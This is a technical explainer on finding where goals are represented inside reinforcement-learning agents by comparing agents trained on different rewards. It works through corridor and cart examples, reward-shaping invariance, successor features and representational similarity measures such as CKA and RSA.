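# Comparing agents trained on different rewards to find where goals are represented

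## The idea of finding goals by comparison

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by giving it a numerical reward after each action and adjusting it to collect more reward over time. The result is usually a neural network, a large collection of numerical weights, and its goal isn't written in any line of code. One proposal for finding the goal is to train several networks in the same environment with different rewards, match up what they have in common, and look for their goals in the remaining differences. This proposal belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies what goes on inside trained networks.

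### Two agents in a corridor

An agent is a system, here a neural network, that chooses actions in an environment and is trained to obtain reward. A simple example of an environment is a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The state of the environment is the cell where the agent stands. The agent has two actions, left and right, which each move it one cell, except that it stays in place if it pushes against the wall at either end. Researchers call these rules the dynamics and write them as a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. In the corridor, these probabilities are all 0 or 1.

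The reward is the number the training process gives the agent at each step. Agent A gets 1 for every step it spends in cell 1 and 0 otherwise. Agent B gets 1 for every step it spends in cell 5 and 0 otherwise. Their situations are the same in every other way.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Judging a policy means adding up rewards over time, and the usual sum, called the return, shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

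G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives two reasons for discounting. A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite even if the interaction never ends, and it gives nearer rewards more weight, which favours reaching the reward quickly. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s. If γ is 0.9 and agent A stays in cell 1 forever, its discounted return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Cell 2 is one step further away, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and each later cell in the corridor is worth 0.9 times the one before it.

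| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: best action | left | left | left | left | left |
| Agent A: value | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 6.56 |
| Agent B: best action | right | right | right | right | right |
| Agent B: value | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In these numbers, the steps between neighbouring values come from the dynamics and the discount, and the direction in which the values rise comes from the reward. In cell 3, both agents have a value of 8.1 but move in opposite directions.

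Experiments on this subject repeatedly use two families of training algorithm. Deep Q-networks (DQN), a value-based method, train a network to estimate the return that would follow each action in each state. Training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state, as *Policy Augmentation* (2021) sets out. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, adjusts action probabilities directly. It pairs an "actor" that picks actions with a "critic" that estimates values, and according to *RL-LLM-DT* (2024) it clips the loss that drives the policy updates. The choice of algorithm matters for a comparison because a DQN network has to output values that depend on the reward, whereas a PPO actor only needs to represent which action to favour, such as left or right.

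### Why watching the agent may not be enough

Suppose training works and agent A goes left from every cell. A's goal might be to be in cell 1, to reach the left-hand wall, or just to go left. All three goals produce the same steps in the corridor where A trained. Different rewards can also make "always left" the best policy, such as a reward of 1 for standing in cell 1, a reward of 100 for standing there, or a reward for every leftward push. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) illustrates this ambiguity in small gridworlds, where a reward function learned from data closely matched the true one in its original environment but gave very different values in a similar environment.

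If cell 1 is red from the start and three more cells are added to its left after training, an agent that pursues the red cell will stop there, while an agent that pursues the wall will walk past it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies failures of this type, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), these failures arise when a proxy goal favours much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but different behaviour afterwards.

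Testing from the outside can catch the problem only if the tester thinks of the red cell, and a capable system will meet more situations than anyone can stage in advance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents, and concludes that behavioural tests need to be supported by examining the internals. Its test case was a language model moving through a two-dimensional grid towards a target. The experimenters varied the grid's size, its obstacles and the structure of the goals, and compared the model's moves with optimal ones. They then trained probes, small predictors that read a quantity off a network's activations, and recovered a coarse map that included the positions of the model and the target. The model's actions were broadly consistent with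 that map. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it to choose its moves.

That gap is why people want to locate goals and not merely infer them. An overseer who knew which part of a network set its goal could inspect that part before deployment, and perhaps change it.

### World models and goal representations

A representation is the set of activations that a network layer produces over a set of inputs. If the inputs are all five cells and the network's middle layer has 64 units, the representation at that layer is a table with 5 rows and 64 columns. Agents A and B each produce one such table, and comparing the agents largely means comparing these tables.

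The comparison tries to separate two kinds of structure. One is a world model, which is internal structure that encodes the state of the environment and how it changes. The term is used in different ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies it to predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens, Abel and colleagues use a stricter sense, in which a world model must approximate the transition function with bounded error, so encoding the current state is not enough. The broad sense is more useful for comparing agents, because two agents in the same corridor could share an encoding of position without sharing any prediction about what a move will do.

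A goal representation is internal structure that determines which outcome an agent pursues, and that can be changed to redirect the agent without making it less competent. In the corridor, swapping the network's preference between its two outputs turns A into B, so strictly by this definition that preference is A's goal representation. The same swap in an agent that runs through a maze would make it run into walls, because its preference for one turn over another is part of its skill, so that preference doesn't qualify. A goal representation in the maze would have to be something that, when changed, sends the agent to a different exit just as skillfully.

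### The comparison argument

With those terms in place, the argument has four steps.

1. Agents A and B face the same dynamics. *True by design: the experimenter builds one environment and changes only the reward.*
2. To do well, each agent needs a model of those dynamics, so training gives each network one. *Empirical, with some theory behind it.*
3. Both world models encode the same environment, so their features should match. *Empirical.*
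4. What does not match should therefore carry the goal. *This follows only if the goal is the one other thing that differs, which is empirical too.*

An experimenter can also apply the argument to a single network. In an early attempt, researchers retrained one agent on a second reward and looked at what changed.

The claim that each agent needs a model has a theorem on its side. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that take a goal as an input and can handle goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence. They let such an agent fall short of the best possible agent's success rate by at most a fraction δ. For n above 1 they prove that the agent's choices alone determine every transition probability P of the environment to within

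√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition happens half the time, the behavior of an agent that is perfect on goals of depth 51 is enough to estimate that probability to within 0.1.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses a chain of five states, much like the corridor, to show why an agent's choices reveal the dynamics of its environment. Left and right moves each have their own probability of success, and an outward move from either end leads back to the centre. The agent's goal is to reach an end and be back at the centre on the next step. Its chance of success is the probability that a left move works if it goes left, or that a right move works if it goes right, so the choice of an agent that chooses well shows which move is more reliable. The proof uses the agent's choices across many goals of this form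 to determine the probabilities. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part.

Richens and colleagues also tried the idea on trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered the transition function with low average error, even though every agent failed completely on some goals. They varied how much experience each agent trained on and gave each agent different goals as inputs. They did not compare agents with different rewards.

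Agents A and B each have one reward, so they are not general agents of that sort. A network can carry out the policy "always left" while ignoring its input. Richens and colleagues do not count a deterministic policy as evidence of a model, because it could be constant. They also prove that an agent that only has to be good at goals for the next step need not learn the dynamics.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an observer learns about an unknown environment from being told which policy is optimal in it for a single given reward. If the observer starts out treating all possible dynamics as equally likely, the answer is n log m bits for n states and m actions, for any reward that isn't the same in every state. For the corridor, that makes 5 bits. The policy "always left" is optimal for A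 in 1/32 of all possible environments with five states and two actions, while fully describing any one of them takes 40 independent probabilities. So a single-reward agent must reflect something about its environment, but possibly very little. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form this information takes inside the agent, and the 5 bits could consist entirely of a fixed preference for left.

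Harder environments should require more of the network than a corridor does, so the premise is more plausible there. Experiments are needed to determine how much more plausible.

The next step, matching features between the two world models, can fail, as a toy example shows. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) describes a 3×3 grid in which the agent earns a reward for reaching the rightmost column, and an otherwise identical grid with the reward in the middle column. A representation that keeps only what is useful for maximising the first reward cannot tell the states apart, because the best action is the same in all of them, so it is useless for the second task. A representation that also keeps what is needed to predict reward transfers well. Two agents with different rewards may therefore discard different information about the same world, and the resulting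 mismatch between their features would look like a difference in goals.

Even two complete world models can look different. One network might store the agent's position in the corridor as a single number from 1 to 5, while another uses five units, one per cell, with exactly one active. A linear map can turn the five units into the single number but not the reverse, so whether the two networks match depends on the direction of the comparison and on which transformations the experimenter allows. Agents trained on the same reward from different random starting weights can also differ in this way, so a difference between A and B means little until we know how much such agents differ.

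The last step assumes that there is a separate thing to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that methods which look for goals inside a network presuppose that goals correspond to distinct internal states and can be listed. They raise a problem of granularity, since winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin are different goals, and it is hard to say which one a system has. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. The corridor example doesn't require going that far, because one can change a structure and see whether the agent goes somewhere else, whatever one calls its goal. But the objection does apply to the comparison, which shows a difference between two networks without showing what goal that difference represents. Agent A's leftover might stand for cell 1, the wall, or going left, and agent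 B differs from A on all three, so comparing them cannot by itself show which is right.

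## What theory says should be shared and what should differ

Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system, includes problems where the world model and the goal are provably separate. Under the separation principle, the best controller for these problems has one part that estimates the state and another that acts on the estimate, and the estimating part stays the same when the goal changes. A single-variable version can be solved by hand.

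### One cart, three costs

A cart sits on a line at position x. At each step the agent pushes it by an amount u, and a random disturbance w moves it a bit further. The agent can't see x directly. It gets a reading y, which is off by a random error v:

x′ = x + u + w,  y = x + v

Both w and v are Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent must minimize the long-run average of Qx² + Ru², where Q sets the penalty for being away from position 0 and R sets the penalty for pushing. The reward is the negative of this sum, so agents with different values of Q and R have different rewards in the same environment.

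The agent first has to estimate x. Let P be the variance of its error just before a new reading arrives. The reading has error variance 1, so the best estimator, the Kalman filter, moves its prediction towards the reading by the fraction L = P/(P + 1). This fraction is the Kalman gain. The correction cuts the error variance to P/(P + 1), and the next disturbance adds 1 to it. Once the process has settled down,

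P = P/(P + 1) + 1, which simplifies to P² = P + 1.

So P is 1.618 and L is 1.618/2.618 = 0.618. Neither Q nor R appears in the calculation. The pushes don't affect the result either, because the agent can add its own push u to its estimate x̂. The error after a push is (x + u + w) − (x̂ + u) = (x − x̂) + w, so u cancels.

The agent then has to choose a push. Suppose that starting the next step at position x will cost Sx² in total from then on, plus a constant that no push can change. The agent should choose u to minimise Ru² + S(x + u)². Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −Kx, with K = S/(S + R). The minimum is x² · SR/(S + R), and adding the current step's Qx² has to give Sx² again:

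S = Q + SR/(S + R), so S² = QS + QR and S = (Q + √(Q² + 4QR))/2.

The agent has only the estimate x̂, not the true state x. Its pushes don't change the size of the estimation error, so the error adds only a constant to the cost, and the best push is −Kx̂.

| Cost (Q, R) | Kalman gain L | S | Control gain K | Variance of x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.618 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 1.17 |
| (1, 10) | 0.618 | 3.70 | 0.270 | 2.14 |
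| (10, 10) | 0.618 | 16.18 | 0.618 | 1.17 |

The Kalman gain and the control gain are both 0.618 only because of the values in the example. When Q and R are both 1, the equations for S and P are the same.

*The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) states the principle for systems with many variables in continuous time, where the best control is again a gain times the Kalman estimate. Separate equations determine this gain and the Kalman gain. The paper adds that early accounts often assumed without proof that the choice of control can't affect the estimation error. In continuous time this needs a proof, because a nonlinear controller might conceivably extract more information from the data. The difficulty doesn't arise in the usual discrete-time version, which covers the cart.

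### What the cart implies for a comparison

An experimenter comparing the (1, 1) and (1, 10) agents would find that their estimators match exactly and that the agents differ only in the readout gain K, a single number that turns the estimate into a push. This is the result that proponents of the comparison argument hope for.

K sets how hard the agent pushes towards position 0, which is the target for both agents. Changing the cost to Q(x − g)² + Ru², where g is the target position, lets them have different targets. The best push becomes −K(x̂ − g), which is −0.618x̂ + 3.09 when Q = R = 1 and g = 5. Changing 3.09 to −3.09 makes the cart settle around −5 just as accurately, so this constant fully qualifies as a goal representation.

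The gain K depends on the dynamics as well as the cost function. If each push moved the cart twice as far, the best K for Q = R = 1 would fall from 0.618 to 0.414, even with the same cost function. So a difference in K is evidence about the goal only because everything else about the two agents is the same.

The last column of the table shows how an identical estimator can look different in two agents. At each step, the agent's push multiplies its estimate by 1 − K, and the new reading then adds a correction with variance L²(P + 1) = 1. The variance V of the estimate therefore settles where V = (1 − K)²V + 1. That gives 1.17 for the (1, 1) agent and 2.14 for the (1, 10) agent, which pushes less and lets the cart drift further. The two agents have different visitation distributions, meaning that their own behaviour takes them to different states in different proportions. If we recorded each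 estimator while its own agent drove the cart, we would see nearly twice as much variance in the (1, 10) agent. The difference disappears when both estimators receive the same readings and pushes, which is one reason to choose a common set of test states before comparing agents.

The combination of a Kalman filter and a separate regulator is provably optimal under assumptions that include linear dynamics, linear observations and a quadratic cost (*Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, 2019). A looser version of this separation applies much more widely. In it, the estimator computes a probability distribution over states, given everything observed so far, and the controller acts on that distribution (*Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, 2025). Whether this works depends mainly on what information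 the controller has when it decides.

Even a small change to the sensor breaks the simple version. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) treats systems in which the control affects the observation as well as the state, and proves that the estimation error then depends on the control. Suppose the cart's reading were y = (1 + u)x + v. A push of −1 would leave only noise. Agents with different costs push differently, so they would have different errors and weight their readings differently. One updating rule that took the push into account could still serve both agents, but its gains would now depend on the cost through the push. Many agents are in this position, because what they see depends on where they go.

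### Rewards that leave no residue

The (1, 1) and (10, 10) agents have different rewards but the same control gain K, because K depends only on the ratio of R to Q. Multiplying the whole cost by 10 doesn't change the estimator or the readout, so comparing the two controllers would reveal no difference. Only S changes, increasing by a factor of 10, and an agent needs S if it also predicts its future costs, as the critic in PPO does.

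Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that multiplying a reward by a positive constant always preserves the optimal policy, and so does potential-based shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. These additions telescope along any path, so the total return from s changes by −Φ(s) whatever the agent does. They also showed that any other change can make the old policy suboptimal, unless one knows more about the environment.

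In the five-cell corridor, where agent A earns reward in cell 1 and agent B earns it in cell 5, shaping can produce a strange result. Take Φ to be A's value minus B's value in each cell:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's value | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 6.56 |
| Φ | 3.44 | 1.71 | 0 | −1.71 | −3.44 |
| A's value after shaping | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| A's best action after shaping | left | left | left | left | left |

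The shaped agent has exactly B's values, which are highest in cell 5, but it still walks to cell 1. Someone who compared only the critics would conclude that it shares B's goal, when it actually shares A's. Comparing values is therefore not enough to tell whether two agents have the same goal.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that shaping lowers the value of a state and the value of every action in it by the same amount, Φ(s). The advantage of an action, which is its value minus the value of the state, therefore stays the same. This makes advantages a better target for comparison than values.

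They also work out how many rewards share an optimal policy once the environment is fixed, and there are far more than scaling and shaping can generate. In the corridor, this recipe produces all the rewards that make "always left" the only optimal policy:

1. Choose any five numbers, one for each cell, to serve as values.
2. Set the reward for going left from each cell to that cell's number minus 0.9 times the number of the cell the agent lands in.
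3. Set the reward for going right to anything below the figure that the same subtraction gives for a rightward move.

Many different rewards can produce the same optimal policy, so finding no remaining difference between two agents is weak evidence that they were trained on the same reward.

Agents that act partly at random reveal more about their reward, because their behaviour depends on its scale. A softmax policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), where β sets how strongly it favours better actions. In cell 3, going left is worth 8.1 to agent A and going right is worth 6.56, so with β = 1 the agent goes left 82% of the time. If the reward is multiplied by 10, it goes left more than 99.9999% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping the reward leaves such a policy unchanged but scaling the reward changes it. The same is true of policies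 that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is a bonus many training methods include. Two agents trained on a reward and on ten times that reward can therefore differ in how consistently they choose the better action, although we would not say they have different goals.

Shaping also makes it harder to separate differences in reward from differences in initialisation. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner receiving shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout training as an unshaped learner whose initial action values include the potential Φ. For a broad class of policies, the two learners behave identically. So for some pairs of agents trained on different rewards, the difference in reward could also be described as a difference in initialisation, which the seed baseline is supposed to measure.

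Rewards that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that depend on which state the agent lands in. They prove that such a reward can be changed so that every action's expected reward stays the same in the original environment but takes any chosen value in a second environment wherever the dynamics differ. Comparing optimal agents in the first environment could not distinguish the two rewards, yet new agents trained on them in the second could behave completely differently.

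### Successor features

The cart's goal sits in a small readout because its cost is quadratic and its dynamics are linear. Successor features apply a similar split to any reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as r = φ · w, where φ is a list of features of what just happened and w is a list of weights saying how much each feature is worth. The value of taking action a in state s and then following a policy π is then

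Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w,

where ψ(s, a) is the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect to collect. Changing the goal means changing w. Their experiments varied only the reward, in a set of navigation tasks and on a simulated robot arm.

ψ depends on the agent's policy as well as on the environment, so we can't simply treat ψ as the world model and w as the goal. In the corridor, let φ record which cell the agent occupies, so that w is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for agent A and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) for agent B. Suppose an agent starts in cell 3 and always goes left, with a discount of 0.9. It gets 1 for being in cell 3 now, 0.9 for cell 2 at the next step, and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 for staying in cell 1 after that, so its ψ is (8.1, 0.9, 1, 0, 0). An agent that always goes right has a ψ of (0, 0, 1, 0.9, 8.1).

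| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ from cell 3, always left | 8.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ψ from cell 3, always right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

Multiplying the upper row by A's weights gives 8.1, the value of cell 3 for agent A. The two rows agree in only one of their five entries, although both describe the same corridor. ψ predicts where the agent will go, which depends on its policy, and the reward shaped that policy. Comparing the two agents' successor features would therefore show a large difference, all of it due to the goal's effect on behaviour. But this difference would not be a goal representation that one could change to redirect the agent.

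Suppose an experimenter replaces agent A's w with B's but keeps A's successor features for going left. In cell 4 the agent now goes right, because one step right reaches cell 5 before the old policy turns it back. In cell 5 it stays put. But from cells 1, 2 and 3, a single step followed by "always left" never reaches cell 5, so both actions score 0 and the agent has no preference. The agent therefore doesn't behave like B in these cells, even though it has B's weights.

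Barreto and colleagues fix this by storing successor features for several policies. In each state, the agent scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score, a rule called generalised policy improvement. If the scores are exact, the agent does at least as well as the best stored policy on any new reward. If the scores can be wrong by up to ε, it falls short of that policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). When the agent stores both "always left" and "always right", B's weights now send it right from every cell. A reward for being in cell 3, which neither policy was trained for, makes it step back and forth between cell 3 and a neighbour. Starting from cell 3, this earns a discounted return of 5.26, compared with 1 for either stored policy. No agent can do better, because it can't stand still in the middle of the corridor. So w can work as a replaceable goal,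 provided the agent already has predictions for more than one policy, which training on a single reward may not supply.

Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula that makes the dependence on the policy plain. If φ records which state the agent is in, the successor features of all states together form the matrix

Ψ = (I − γP^π)⁻¹,

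where P^π contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy π. The corridor's own rules are the same for A and B, but "always left" and "always right" turn them into different matrices P^π. If both agents computed Ψ for some common policy, such as moving at random, they would get the same Ψ, though it would only tell them the value of moving at random.

Tse and colleagues study an alternative, the default representation, which avoids that limit but has limits of its own. The agent is penalized for departing from a fixed default policy, and a matrix Z replaces Ψ. Given Z and the rewards in the terminal states (those that end an episode), a linear equation yields the exponentials of the optimal values. Z depends on the dynamics, the default policy and the rewards in all the other states. If cells 1 and 5 ended the episode and every step in between gave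 a reward of −1, agents A and B could have exactly the same Z and differ only in the rewards at those two cells. In a four-room grid with four goal cells, Tse and colleagues changed only the rewards at those cells, and this method computed an optimal policy for each new set of rewards directly. The policies are optimal for the problem with the penalty, which isn't quite the original problem. If two agents' rewards differ in any non-terminal state, their Z matrices differ too. Agents with different goals can therefore share a part, but what belongs in it depends on where their rewards differ.

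### An optimal solution that factors does not make a network factor

All of these results describe optimal solutions or ways of writing value functions. Training a network on reward constrains its outputs but leaves its internal organization mostly open. The network may even discard parts of the state that don't affect its reward, so that two agents don't share a complete state estimator. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments*, Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues (2016) expect a Q-network to learn features that are informative about both where its policy leads and which states bring reward, but they warn that one can't assume it clearly separates the two.

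To fix this, they built the separation into the network. One part extracts features from camera images and is trained both to predict the reward and to let a decoder reconstruct the image. A second part computes the successor features, and a weight vector holds the reward. They then moved agents from one simulated maze to another in which the target and the objects had changed places. After retraining on the new maze, an ordinary DQN reached the target in the old one from only 4 of 50 starting points, while their agent reached it from all 50. The result is only weak evidence about how the DQN had arranged its knowledge before retraining, because their method also kept what it needed to recover its old policy, and because they changed the layout of the maze along with the target.

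The cart shows how completely an optimal controller can blur the split. The controller described above stores the estimate x̂, updates it from each reading and multiplies it by −K. But substituting one formula into the other gives a rule that never mentions an estimate:

new push = (1 − L)(1 − K) × last push − KL × new reading

A network could store its last push, apply this rule and drive the cart exactly as well. The two coefficients are 0.146 and 0.382 for the (1, 1) agent, and 0.279 and 0.167 for the (1, 10) agent. Both coefficients contain K, so both differ between the agents, and the agents have no weight in common.

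The two networks' activations don't match either. When both networks receive a reading of 1 followed by readings of 0, the first agent's network stores −0.382, −0.056 and −0.008, and the second's stores −0.167, −0.047 and −0.013. Their ratio goes from 2.3 to 1.2 to 0.6, so no fixed rescaling turns one sequence into the other. The mismatch arises because each network's rule builds in the assumption that its own pushes moved the cart. If each agent drives its own cart, the stored number is always an exact multiple of the estimate x̂, and a linear probe would find x̂ in both networks, but the two agents then visit different states again.

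## Measuring how similar two agents' representations are

How alike the two cart controllers looked depended on their implementation and on the inputs they received. An experimenter has to settle such matters before comparing trained agents. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose n states and present the same n states to both agents.
2. Record the activations at one layer of each network. This gives a table X for agent A and a table Y for agent B, each with one row per state and one column per unit.
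3. Centre both tables by subtracting each column's mean, so that every unit averages zero over the chosen states.
4. Compute a similarity score from X and Y.
5. Compute the same score between agents trained on the same reward from different random initialisations. This is the seed baseline, and a score for A and B is evidence of a difference in reward only if it shows less similarity than the baseline.

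Two networks with the same architecture can compute the same feature at different depths, so it is safer to measure the similarity of every pair of layers than to compare only layers at the same position.

### Choosing the states

If each agent generates its own states by acting, their representations can look different even when the networks are identical. For example, agent A always goes left in the five-cell corridor. Suppose one of its units holds the number of the cell it stands in. Starting from cell 5, the agent passes through cells 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Starting from cell 3, it passes through 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. If we line up the two runs step by step, the squared correlation between the unit's activations is only 0.78, although both runs come from the same network.

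Row 2 of one table describes cell 4 and row 2 of the other describes cell 2, so comparing the tables is meaningless. They do have the same number of samples, which *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes is necessary, but that isn't enough. Different rewards make the mismatch worse because they lead agents to visit states with different frequencies. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines similarity only for models that receive the same inputs. For an agent with memory, the input is a whole history of observations, so both agents need the same history.

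A common set of states could come from a random policy or from pooling the states that each agent visits, but neither choice is neutral. If agent A almost never enters cell 5, training has done little to shape its activations there, and a mismatch in that cell may reflect only the lack of training. One precaution is to score states that both agents visit often separately from states that only one visits.

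The choice of which inputs to compare can matter more than the effect under study. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested how well 27 representations of speech, most of them from neural networks, reproduced the acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. The gap they wanted to measure, between pre-trained models and simple spectral features, was 0.0545. Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of vowels had no measurable effect. The study did not vary rewards, but the same problem arises when choosing the states on which to compare agents, because a feature related to the goal may vary in only some of them.

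### Five measures

**Linear CKA** (centred kernel alignment) is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The table YᵀX contains, up to a constant factor, the covariance of every unit in B with every unit in A. The score runs from 0 to 1, and with a single unit in each network it equals their squared correlation. According to Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who proposed it for comparing networks, linear CKA doesn't change if we rotate or reflect either representation or multiply all of it by one positive number. It does change if we stretch some directions more than others.

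**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) starts with the distance between every pair of states within each network. For n states that makes n(n − 1)/2 distances per network, and

RSA = the rank correlation between A's distances and B's distances.

The analyst chooses the distance measure. With Euclidean distance, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and constant shifts of the representations leave the similarity score unchanged. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that the score depends only on the order of the distances, so any distortion that preserves their order also leaves it unchanged.

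**Procrustes distance** rotates or reflects one representation until it lies as close as possible to the other:

d² = min ‖X − YQ‖² over all rotations and reflections Q = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖\*,

where ‖·‖\* is the sum of the singular values. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first centre each table and divide it by its norm, so that d² runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2. After that step, constant shifts and uniform scaling no longer matter. Both tables need the same number of columns, so networks of different widths need some preprocessing. The matrix Q is an alignment map, a fitted transformation from one network's activations to another's.

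**Linear regression** allows a looser alignment map. It predicts A's activations from B's with any matrix M:

R² = 1 − min ‖X − YM‖² / ‖X‖² over all M.

When X is predicted from Y by linear regression, any invertible linear transformation of Y leaves R² unchanged, but the same transformation of X can change it. R² also depends on which network is predicted from the other. If network A encodes the agent's cell as a single number and network B uses one unit per cell, predicting A from B gives an R² of 1, and predicting B from A gives 0.25. Linear CKA, which is symmetric, gives 0.5, although both networks encode the cell exactly.

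Regression also needs many more states than units. Kornblith and colleagues prove that no similarity index unaffected by invertible linear transformations can distinguish between full-rank representations with at least as many units as states. With 64 units and the corridor's five cells, regression on the activations of nearly any network that tells the cells apart would perfectly predict any other network's activations.

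**Mutual nearest neighbours** compares local surroundings. For each state i, list the k states closest to it in A's representation, N_A(i), and the k closest in B's, N_B(i). The score is the average overlap:

mNN = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives the chance level as k/(n − 1), the average score for two unrelated representations. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a variant that compares the same neighbour lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap by the number of distinct states across the two lists. Both scores depend only on the neighbour lists, so they could miss a goal's effect if it pushed a whole room of states far away from the rest without changing which states are neighbours inside the room.

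### Goal differences that these measures miss

Klabunde and colleagues note that a similarity measure can't distinguish two representations if a transformation it is invariant to turns one into the other. This causes some problems when comparing representations of goals.

The two carts with targets at 5 and −5 might each have a unit that holds x̂ − g, the estimated distance from the target. These units would differ by exactly 10 in every state. That constant is the entire difference between the goals, and centring removes it before any of the five formulas apply. Similarly, the carts with gains of 0.618 and 0.270 might each have a unit that holds the next push. On the same set of states, one unit's activations would be a fixed multiple of the other's, so the two would match perfectly on all five measures.

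Reflection can hide a goal in the same way. Suppose agents A and B each have a unit that holds the agent's own value for each cell of the corridor. B's values are A's in reverse order, and the two units give these scores:

| Measure | Perfect match | A's values against B's |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.985 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | 1 | 0.82 |
| Procrustes d² | 0 | 0.015 |
| Linear regression R² | 1 | 0.985 |
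| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 1 | 0.40 (chance 0.25) |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 1 | 1 (chance 0.50) |

The correlation between the units is −0.992. CKA squares the correlation, which removes the minus sign, and Procrustes and regression flip one unit to fit the other. RSA and nearest neighbours use only distances, which a flip doesn't change. Their match is imperfect only because the values are spaced slightly unevenly, and with k = 2 the nearest-neighbour match is perfect.

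RSA can also miss differences between agents. If two agents both seek cell 1, but one was trained with a discount factor of 1/2 and the other with 1/3, their values fall at different rates with distance from the goal. Ranking pairs of cells by their difference in value still gives the same order for both agents, so RSA between the two value units is exactly 1.

An experimenter can't simply forbid flips and shifts, because the units of two networks have no natural correspondence. Only output units have a fixed meaning, such as "left". Klabunde and colleagues warn against using representational measures on outputs, since a measure that allows reordering would treat two models as equivalent even if they put all their probability on different answers. For example, it would match agent A, which always outputs "left", with agent B, which always outputs "right".

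### One goal feature among a hundred

A goal feature can also be too small to register. Suppose agents A and B share 100 independent features, each with variance 1 over the chosen states, and each agent has one private feature, also with variance 1, that encodes its goal. All features are independent of one another. The covariance table YᵀX then has 100 entries of 1, for the shared features, and zeros elsewhere, so its squared norm is 100. The table XᵀX has 101 entries of 1 on its diagonal, so its norm is √101, and the same holds for YᵀY. Therefore

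CKA = 100 / (√101 · √101) = 100/101 = 0.990.

If the shared features have a variance of 9 instead, each contributes 9² = 81 to the numerator and the denominator, while the private features still contribute 1 to the denominator. CKA rises to 8100/8101 = 0.9999, even though the goals are as different as before. Kornblith and colleagues explain that linear CKA compares every principal direction of one representation with every principal direction of the other, and weights each comparison by the product of the two variances. A matching direction with nine times the variance in both representations therefore counts 81 times as much.

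If agents with the same reward and different initialisations typically score 0.95, neither result would stand out from that baseline. When the shared features have unit variance, each agent could have five private features before the score fell below 0.95. When the shared features have variance 9, each agent could have 426 private features, over four times as many as they share. If instead each agent had one private feature with variance 9 and the shared features had variance 1, the score would drop to 0.55. CKA depends heavily on how much a feature varies, which may have little to do with how much it affects behaviour.

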